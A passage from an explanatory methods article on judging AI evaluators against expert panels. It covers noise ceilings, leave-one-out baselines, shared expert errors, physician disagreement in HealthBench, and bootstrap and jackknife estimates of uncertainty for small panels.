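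A researcher who wants to know how closely a judge matches the profession should use the lower ceiling. Maier and colleagues similarly concede that the true ceiling is lower if the aim is to test whether a model captures what brains have in common, because only the signals that most people share should then count. They still expect some underestimation, because people express even shared signals to different degrees.

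The choice matters most when a developer trains a judge on ratings from the panel that will later test it. A judge that learned the five experts' average opinion perfectly would correlate at 0.97 with their mean, well above the profession's ceiling. It would correlate at only 0.86 with the mean of five new experts, below the 0.91 of a judge that reproduces only the signal. The developer can detect this only by testing the judge on experts whose ratings were not used to train it.

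### Separating taste from carelessness

We can't separate taste from carelessness unless the experts rate some reports twice. An expert's first and second ratings of a report share the signal and the expert's taste, so they correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Two different experts' ratings share only the signal, so they correlate at 0.5. The difference between the correlations, 0.3, is the variance due to taste, and the remaining 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 is due to carelessness.

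| An expert's two ratings | Two experts | Taste | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Panels of five experts with these properties would all have a baseline of 0.63, so a researcher can't tell from the baseline which kind of panel they have.

With a larger dataset, researchers can fit a variance-components model, which estimates separate variances for differences between items (the signal), differences in strictness between experts, combinations of expert and item (taste), and whatever is left (carelessness). Ratings of beauty provide extreme examples of the last two. People who rate the beauty of unfamiliar abstract objects twice are fairly consistent with themselves but hardly agree with each other. When they rate random patterns of coloured squares, they agree neither with each other nor with their own earlier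 ratings. The leave-one-out baseline is close to zero in both cases, but only the ratings of objects reflect stable opinions that a personalised judge could learn.

Repeat ratings help in telling carelessness from taste, but they are an inefficient way to make a panel more reliable. If five experts rate every report twice, averaging halves the variance due to carelessness but leaves the variance due to taste unchanged, and the panel's reliability rises from 0.83 to 0.86. Ten experts who each rate every report once provide the same number of ratings and a reliability of 0.91. It is sensible to repeat only a sample of the reports, after a gap long enough for the experts to forget their first ratings, because remembering them would make the experts look more consistent than they are.

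Specialists can disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The same preference can count as taste in one panel and as signal in another. If one hospital teaches its physicians to distrust a certain drug, that distrust is a stable difference between them and the other experts on a national panel. On a panel drawn only from that hospital, every expert would share the distrust, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

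### Errors that experts share

Suppose the correct scores of the reports have a variance of 0.5, an error that all the experts share has a variance of 0.1, and each expert's independent error has a variance of 0.4. Any two experts' scores then have a correlation of 0.6, so a researcher would conclude that R1 is 0.6. For a panel of five, the estimated noise ceiling is √(0.6 / 0.68) = 0.94.

A judge that always gives the correct score has a correlation of only √(0.5 / 0.68) = 0.86 with the panel mean, while one that makes the experts' shared error reaches the full 0.94. A developer who adjusted the correct judge to close this gap would be training it to make that error.

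The baseline is less misleading here. Against the mean of four colleagues, a held-out expert scores 0.72 and the correct judge scores 0.85. The correct judge looks deficient only when the researcher compares its score with the ceiling.

If ρ is the correlation between two experts' errors, the error in a mean of k experts has a variance of

E × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first stays at ρE. In the example, E is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so even an unlimited panel has an error variance of 0.1. Dividing E by the error variance of the mean gives the number of independent experts who would do equally well:

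k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Experts | Worth in independent experts, ρ = 0.2 | Worth in independent experts, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The Spearman-Brown formula does not reveal this problem. It predicts that panel reliability will approach 1 as the panel grows, but a large panel can reliably measure the signal its experts share and still miss the correct score.

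### What 32 model judges are worth

Groups of AI judges have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 language models to label 1,000 items from each of three language-inference tests, which involve tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people. They compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who chose it.

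They expressed the result as the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would have the same expected squared error. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels, one person's label has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54 from that split. The split among m people's labels has an expected error of 0.54/m. On the three tests, the 32 models together had the same squared error as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. For a different group of 32 models that rated online comments for toxicity, the figure was 1.5.

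Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three tests. Their published figures imply that the average covariance between the models' errors is about 42%, 32% and 34% of the average variance, roughly as in the right-hand column of the table above.

For some purposes, these counts make the models look worse than they are. If all 32 models chose the most popular label, preferred by 60% of people, their squared error would be 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, and the whole group would be worth only 0.54/0.26 = 2.1 people. But the models also share mistakes. When Li and colleagues scored each model only on whether it matched the most common human label, the 32 models amounted to about two independent votes.

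A weaker judge can therefore be more useful than a strong one that repeats the others' errors. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, yet the accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but any gain from adding less accurate models is surprising. By the same logic, a researcher should recruit experts who trained in different places, even if the most highly rated candidates all come from one hospital.

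### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the variance in HealthBench's physician verdicts comes from. They treated each criterion applied to one chatbot answer as a case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Consistent differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance. Another 15.8% came from the criteria, since chatbots meet some criteria more often than others. Neither source explained the remaining 81.8%.

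Borgohain and Mariathas overestimate disagreement by attributing the whole 81.8% to disagreement over particular cases and inconsistency within physicians. Their model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% also includes differences between cases that the physicians agree about, such as one answer clearly meeting a criterion and another clearly missing it. Their figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the rate at which two physicians disagree. Here that is about 0.11, or 62% of the total variance of 0.18. About 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are therefore disagreement or inconsistency, and about 22 are differences between cases that the physicians agree about.

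Stable differences between physicians may also be larger than the 2.4% suggests, since that figure covers only overall strictness. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criteria themselves fell by half. Physicians probably interpret some criteria differently and apply their interpretations consistently.

Most of the obvious explanations for disagreement failed. No pair of medical specialties differed significantly, and a model that used the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance. One useful clue came from labels that physicians had given the conversations in a separate exercise:

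| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

This is good evidence that unsettled medical questions are not the main cause of disagreement. Physicians can agree that the right response to an unsettled question is to admit the uncertainty. But if a conversation doesn't mention the patient's age, each physician has to assume one, and opposite verdicts can both be right under different assumptions. A benchmark designer can prevent that disagreement by stating the age.

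However, the three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Based on the pathologists' results, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder. They can't check this, because no physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice.

### Comparing a judge with the whole distribution

If experts disagree for good reasons, a single correct label for each item may be the wrong target. Suppose 60% of physicians would pass a report and 40% would fail it. If a judge is scored against the majority label, it gets no credit for failing this report, just as it would get none for failing a report that every physician would pass. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the full distribution of labels, so that researchers can tell a judge that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

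The majority vote can also misrepresent what the experts think. Suppose 40 out of 100 physicians consider "fail" the only reasonable verdict. The other 60 would accept either verdict but choose "pass" if they have to pick one. "Pass" wins by 60 to 40, so an AI judge that outputs "fail" is marked wrong even though all 100 physicians accept that verdict.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, therefore recommend asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They prove that researchers can't reconstruct these sets from forced choices, even if nobody makes a mistake, unless the form includes an option such as "both". In their simulations, forced choices usually impaired the selection of a judge more than people's mistakes did. Mistakes lower every judge's score in a similar way, but a forced choice favours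 whichever judge resolves ambiguous cases as people do.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using sets of acceptable verdicts.

The main reply is that many users need one decision per item, such as whether to block a comment, and a judge that predicts the distribution well can still make bad decisions. In the early version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on online comments that people had rated as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". The data don't show how many people in the last group would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values. If none of that group would have, Mistral Small ranked best by squared error between distributions, but its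 decisions to block or allow matched people's on 6% of comments, compared with 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 40% of the group would have, Mistral Small's decisions matched people's on every comment and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 42%.

But a decision can depend on more than the majority verdict. Guerdan and colleagues apply a cutoff to the distribution, for example by blocking a comment if at least half of the raters would call it toxic. A hospital might want a second look at any report that 20% of physicians consider dangerous, and to apply that cutoff it must know what share of physicians hold that view. This reply is therefore a reason to test a judge's decisions while keeping the distribution.

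The stronger objections to matching the distribution of expert verdicts are that measuring it requires paying many experts and that it includes their careless mistakes. Three experts will be unanimous 28% of the time on a report that splits the profession 60 to 40, so a small panel often misses the disagreement. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those based on the whole population for 30% of items. And if experts mistakenly fail 10% of sound reports, a judge that reproduces their distribution will treat each sound report as having a 10% chance of deserving to fail. Matching the distribution is therefore a good goal only when experts disagree because they hold different defensible opinions.

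### Data that would tell the causes apart

An ordinary panel, in which each expert gives one verdict per item, can't distinguish these causes. Three additions to the study would help:

| Addition | Carelessness | Stable differences | Shared errors | No single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rate some items again | Verdicts often change | Verdicts rarely change | Verdicts rarely change | Verdicts may change |
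| Experts mark every verdict they would accept | Usually one | Usually one, which differs between experts | Usually one, the same for all | Often more than one |
| Researchers compare the panel with later outcomes or with experts trained elsewhere | Average is about right | Average is about right if the panel is varied | Average is wrong | Outcomes may not settle the question |

Repeat ratings alone cannot show whether an expert was careless or considers both verdicts reasonable, since either could lead the expert to choose "pass" in March and "fail" in May. Asking which verdicts the expert would accept distinguishes the two cases.

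For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas's top priority is to show physicians the same case twice. Next, they want physicians to flag the combinations of criterion and answer that lack information. Researchers could then supply the missing details and see whether the disagreement disappears.

The first two additions in the table take fairly little extra work. If five experts rate 30 of 100 reports again, they add 150 ratings to the original 500, and letting them mark every acceptable verdict requires only a small change to the form. Detecting shared errors takes more work because it requires real outcomes or a second panel.

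## How precise a baseline from a few experts can be

Suppose a judge scores 0.68 and the held-out experts score 0.63 against the same colleagues. With five experts and 100 reports, that lead of 0.05 is very weak evidence that the judge is better. In the running example, a judge exactly as good as an expert would lead or trail by at least that much in more than a third of studies.

The scores depend partly on chance, because another 100 reports or another five experts would have given different ones. Whether both sources of chance matter depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know whether a judge is as good as its own five physicians only has to allow for the choice of reports, while a developer who claims that the judge is as good as physicians in general has to allow for the choice of both reports and physicians. Sometimes the items aren't a sample. Schütt and colleagues give the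 example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers, so there were no others to generalise to.

Ignoring one of these two sources of error can make a test unreliable. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models of the brain that were equally good over 1,000 experimental conditions, then compared them on a small sample of those conditions. With 40 people, tests that allowed only for the choice of people found a false difference 60% of the time, when they should have found one 5% of the time. Adding people made the problem worse, because the tests then measured more precisely which model happened to suit the sampled conditions.

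### Uncertainty from the items

For a single correlation r across N items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about

(1 − r²) / √(N − 1)

With r = 0.6 and 100 reports, the standard error is 0.64 / 9.95 = 0.064, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.73. The bias from scoring the judge against all n experts and each expert against n − 1 was only 0.03 for three experts and 0.02 for five. It is still worth removing because adding reports doesn't shrink it.

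A leave-one-out baseline is more precise than a single correlation because it averages several. The table gives large-sample approximations for 100 reports and R1 = 0.5, assuming normally distributed ratings and a judge exactly as good as an expert.

| Experts | Standard error of the baseline | Spread of held-out scores divided by √n | Standard error of judge minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.062 |
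| 5 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Unlimited | 0.025 | 0 | 0.043 |

The standard errors in the last column are smaller than they would be if the judge's score and the baseline were independent. With five experts, the standard error is 0.058 for the judge's score and 0.042 for the baseline. If the two were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.072. It is actually 0.055, because the two scores rise and fall together. Both correlations go up if the 100 reports happen to vary a lot in quality, and both go down if the colleagues happen to misjudge a report. Analysing the difference directly improves precision as much as having 70% more reports would. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap loses this advantage.

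Even so, detecting a small gap takes many reports. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10, a study with five experts needs about 240 reports. It needs about 940 for a gap of 0.05 and about 5,900 for a gap of 0.02. Five experts and 100 reports are easily enough to distinguish a perfect judge, at 0.89, from a typical expert, at 0.63, but too few to determine whether a judge at 0.66 is slightly better or slightly worse than the experts.

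### Why the held-out scores are not independent

Dividing the standard deviation of the five held-out scores by √5, as if they were five separate measurements, typically gives half the true standard error (third column of the table).

Experts A and B are scored on the same reports. Each is part of the other's reference, and the same three colleagues complete both references. If A and B happen to agree unusually well on these reports, both their scores go up. Over repeated studies, any two held-out scores would correlate at about 0.36. The average of the held-out scores therefore varies more from study to study than the spread within one study suggests.

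Cross-validation in machine learning has the same problem. Researchers train a model on most of the data and test it on the rest, then repeat this with a different part held out each time. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) attributes the problem to the overlap between training sets. In an example from *Cross-validation* (2021), the usual estimate of the variance is 2.65 times too small, so confidence intervals are too narrow by a factor of 1.6. For the panel of five, the estimate would be nearly four times too small.

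Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of this variance from a single run of cross-validation is unbiased for all kinds of data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) avoids this limit by independently repeating the whole procedure at least twice. The equivalent for a baseline would be a second panel with its own set of reports, which would be too expensive for most studies. Reshuffling the same five experts doesn't count as an independent repetition.

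Pairwise agreement scores are not independent either. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, describe a method that correlates one person's brain activity during a story with another person's, or with the average of everyone else's. *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI* applied the pairwise version to 37 people, which gave 666 correlations. Each person appears in 36 of them, so they amount to far fewer than 666 independent pieces of evidence, and the study therefore used a resampling test instead of a textbook formula.

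### Resampling the items

A bootstrap imitates new studies by drawing from the data at hand. To allow for the choice of items, the researcher:

1. draws N items at random from the original N, with repeats allowed, and keeps each item's ratings from the judge and all the experts together
2. recomputes the judge's score, the baseline and the difference between them
3. repeats this a few thousand times and takes the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error.

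The bootstrap works for any agreement measure, and it accounts for the dependence between held-out scores because it recomputes the whole baseline for each resample. The researcher has to resample the right unit, however. The 1,296 decisions in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues came from 159 cases, and errors on the same case may be correlated, so a bootstrap should resample cases rather than individual decisions.

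### Resampling the experts

Drawing experts with replacement is harder because the same expert can be drawn twice. With five experts, 96% of the draws contain a repeat. Suppose the draw is A, A, B, C and D. When the researcher holds out one copy of A, the other copy stays in the reference, so A is partly compared with herself.

In the running example, this raises the average baseline from 0.63 to 0.72. The judge has no copy of itself in the panel, and its average falls slightly, to 0.60, because a reference with repeated experts contains fewer different people. A judge exactly as good as an expert would therefore appear to be 0.12 worse.

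Schütt and colleagues had a similar problem with repeated conditions. They leave out comparisons of a picture with itself, because any model correctly predicts no difference. For a baseline, the researcher can remove every copy of the held-out expert from the reference and score the judge against the same reduced reference. The references are then smaller than in the real study, which lowers both scores a little, so it is safer to use the bootstrap only for the standard error and centre the interval on the original result. Another option is the jackknife, which drops one expert at a time, recomputes everything and never creates duplicates.

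Neither method can make up for a tiny sample. On average, a bootstrap over n experts gives only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which makes the standard error 11% too small with five experts and 18% too small with three. Multiplying the variance by n/(n − 1) corrects this on average, but a standard deviation estimated from five experts is still typically off by about a third.

Schütt and colleagues recommend a t-test, which allows for the small number of people, over an interval taken directly from the bootstrap results. They point out that if a study has five people and a model's score is positive for all of them, every resampled average is positive too, so the result is significant at any level under the simple bootstrap. A 95% interval based on the t-distribution extends 2.8 standard errors each way for five experts and 4.3 for three, instead of the usual 2.0.

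The three physicians in the study by Zhao and colleagues scored 0.913, 0.918 and 0.883. Dividing the standard deviation of these scores by √3 gives a standard error of 0.011, and multiplying that by 4.3 gives an interval of about 0.86 to 0.95 for the average score of physicians in general. The judge's score of 0.930 falls inside this interval, which should probably be wider because the standard error ignores the overlap between references. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the judge would beat other physicians, though it is reasonable evidence about these three.

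### Resampling both

Schütt and colleagues show that drawing items and experts at the same time, the obvious way to allow for both kinds of luck, counts part of the variance three times. They divide the true variance into a part from the choice of people, a part from the choice of conditions, and noise, which includes reactions of particular people to particular conditions. Drawing only people captures the first part plus the noise, drawing only conditions captures the second part plus the noise, and drawing both captures both parts plus three times the noise.

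Their correction combines the three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 × (experts only + items only) − both

Suppose the true variances, in units of 0.0001, are 10 for experts, 15 for items and 15 for noise, a total of 40. The experts-only bootstrap gives 10 + 15 = 25, the items-only bootstrap gives 15 + 15 = 30, and the joint bootstrap gives 10 + 15 + 3 × 15 = 70. The correction gives 2 × (25 + 30) − 70 = 40, which matches the true total. The corrected standard error is therefore 0.063. The uncorrected joint bootstrap would have given 0.084 and hidden many real differences.

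For small panels there is an exact version:

n/(n − 1) × experts only + N/(N − 1) × items only − nN/((n − 1)(N − 1)) × (both − experts only − items only)

Chance can make the result negative, so Schütt and colleagues don't let it fall below the value from either single bootstrap or rise above the value from the joint one. In simulated brain scans, the corrected method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 conditions. A wrong model significantly beat the true one in only 0.3% of the simulations, but such errors were unlikely anyway because the wrong models were often clearly worse.

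Most studies of AI judges have enough items but far fewer than 20 experts. The formula also assumes that the score is a simple average over people, which is true of a judge's mean correlation with individual experts but only roughly true of a leave-one-out baseline. With three to five experts, using the corrected bootstrap is better than ignoring the variation among experts, but its intervals can't be called reliable.

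### Uncertainty in a fraction of the ceiling

When experts agree reasonably well, uncertainty about the noise ceiling hardly matters. With five experts, 100 reports and R1 = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.91, and its standard error from the choice of reports is only 0.014.

When they barely agree, it matters a great deal. If R1 is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.46, and a judge that correlates at 0.70 with the signal scores 0.32. But the average pairwise correlation has a standard error of 0.036, so the estimate of R1 could easily be 0.02 or 0.12:

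| Estimated R1 | Estimated ceiling | Judge's 0.32 as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 105% |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 0.12 | 0.64 | 50% |

In about 8% of studies the estimate would be negative and the ceiling undefined. Setting negative estimates to zero biases weak ceilings upwards. Maier and colleagues show that in the worst case this bias falls only with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving it takes 16 times as many items. For a strong signal, doubling the number of items halves the bias.

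When bootstrapping the fraction, the researcher should recompute the score and the ceiling from the same draw, since they tend to vary together, and report how many draws gave no usable ceiling.

The interval that Maier and colleagues recommend, 0.50 to 0.79 in the running example, accounts for uncertainty about how far the true ceiling is above its lower bound, but not for sampling error from the choice of reports. With 100 reports, including that error in both ends widens the interval to about 0.39 to 0.92.

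### More experts or more items

The table shows how precisely different designs estimate the gap between the judge's correlation with the signal and the average expert's, for a project that can pay for 500 ratings. The last column assumes that experts' correlations with the signal vary across the profession with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Design | Standard error, these experts | Standard error, experts in general |
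|---|---|---|
| 2 experts, 250 reports | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| 3 experts, 167 reports | 0.059 | 0.083 |
| 5 experts, 100 reports | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| 10 experts, 50 reports | 0.073 | 0.080 |

Three experts are enough to support a claim about the panel itself, and the remaining money is better spent on more reports. Five or more are better if the claim is about the whole profession. Neighbouring designs differ little, so a project that can find only four experts has little reason to worry. These recommendations follow the general advice of Schütt and colleagues to collect more of whatever currently limits generalisation.

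*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with one rating per item to studies with two ratings per item and half as many documents. The single-rated studies gave more stable rankings, so the paper recommends spending the budget on more items rather than second ratings. But a study with one rating per item can't produce a leave-one-expert-out baseline, because there is no second expert's rating to compare with the held-out expert's.

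Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend more raters. They resampled real ratings to create two artificial models, one that matched people and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell them apart. On 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, 1,000 ratings were enough when the measure compared whole distributions of ratings, and the best split was 100 raters on each of ten conversations. When the measure was accuracy against the most common label, 5,000 ratings were needed, with 40 per conversation.

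They also show that ignoring who gave each rating understates the uncertainty. When raters are drawn separately for each conversation, one person's strictness can cancel out, although in reality it affects every conversation that person rates. With 5,000 ratings, drawing raters this way lowered the p-value for accuracy from 0.045 to 0.019. On a set of online comments, accounting for raters who had worked through the same batches of 20 raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

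These numbers don't apply well to experts. Hiring 100 cardiologists to read ten reports is impractical, and ten reports would be weak evidence about the rest. Crowd workers are also cheap to recruit, while finding and training another specialist may cost more than all of that specialist's ratings.

If the experts' time is the main cost, a project can recruit ten experts and have each rate half of the 100 reports, with five experts per report and overlapping groups. This takes the same 500 ratings as a full panel of five but samples twice as many experts. The researcher then has to compare each held-out expert only with colleagues who rated the same reports, after subtracting differences in strictness. A pilot with a few experts and 30 or 40 reports can roughly show whether the experts or the reports vary more before the project spends the rest of its budget.
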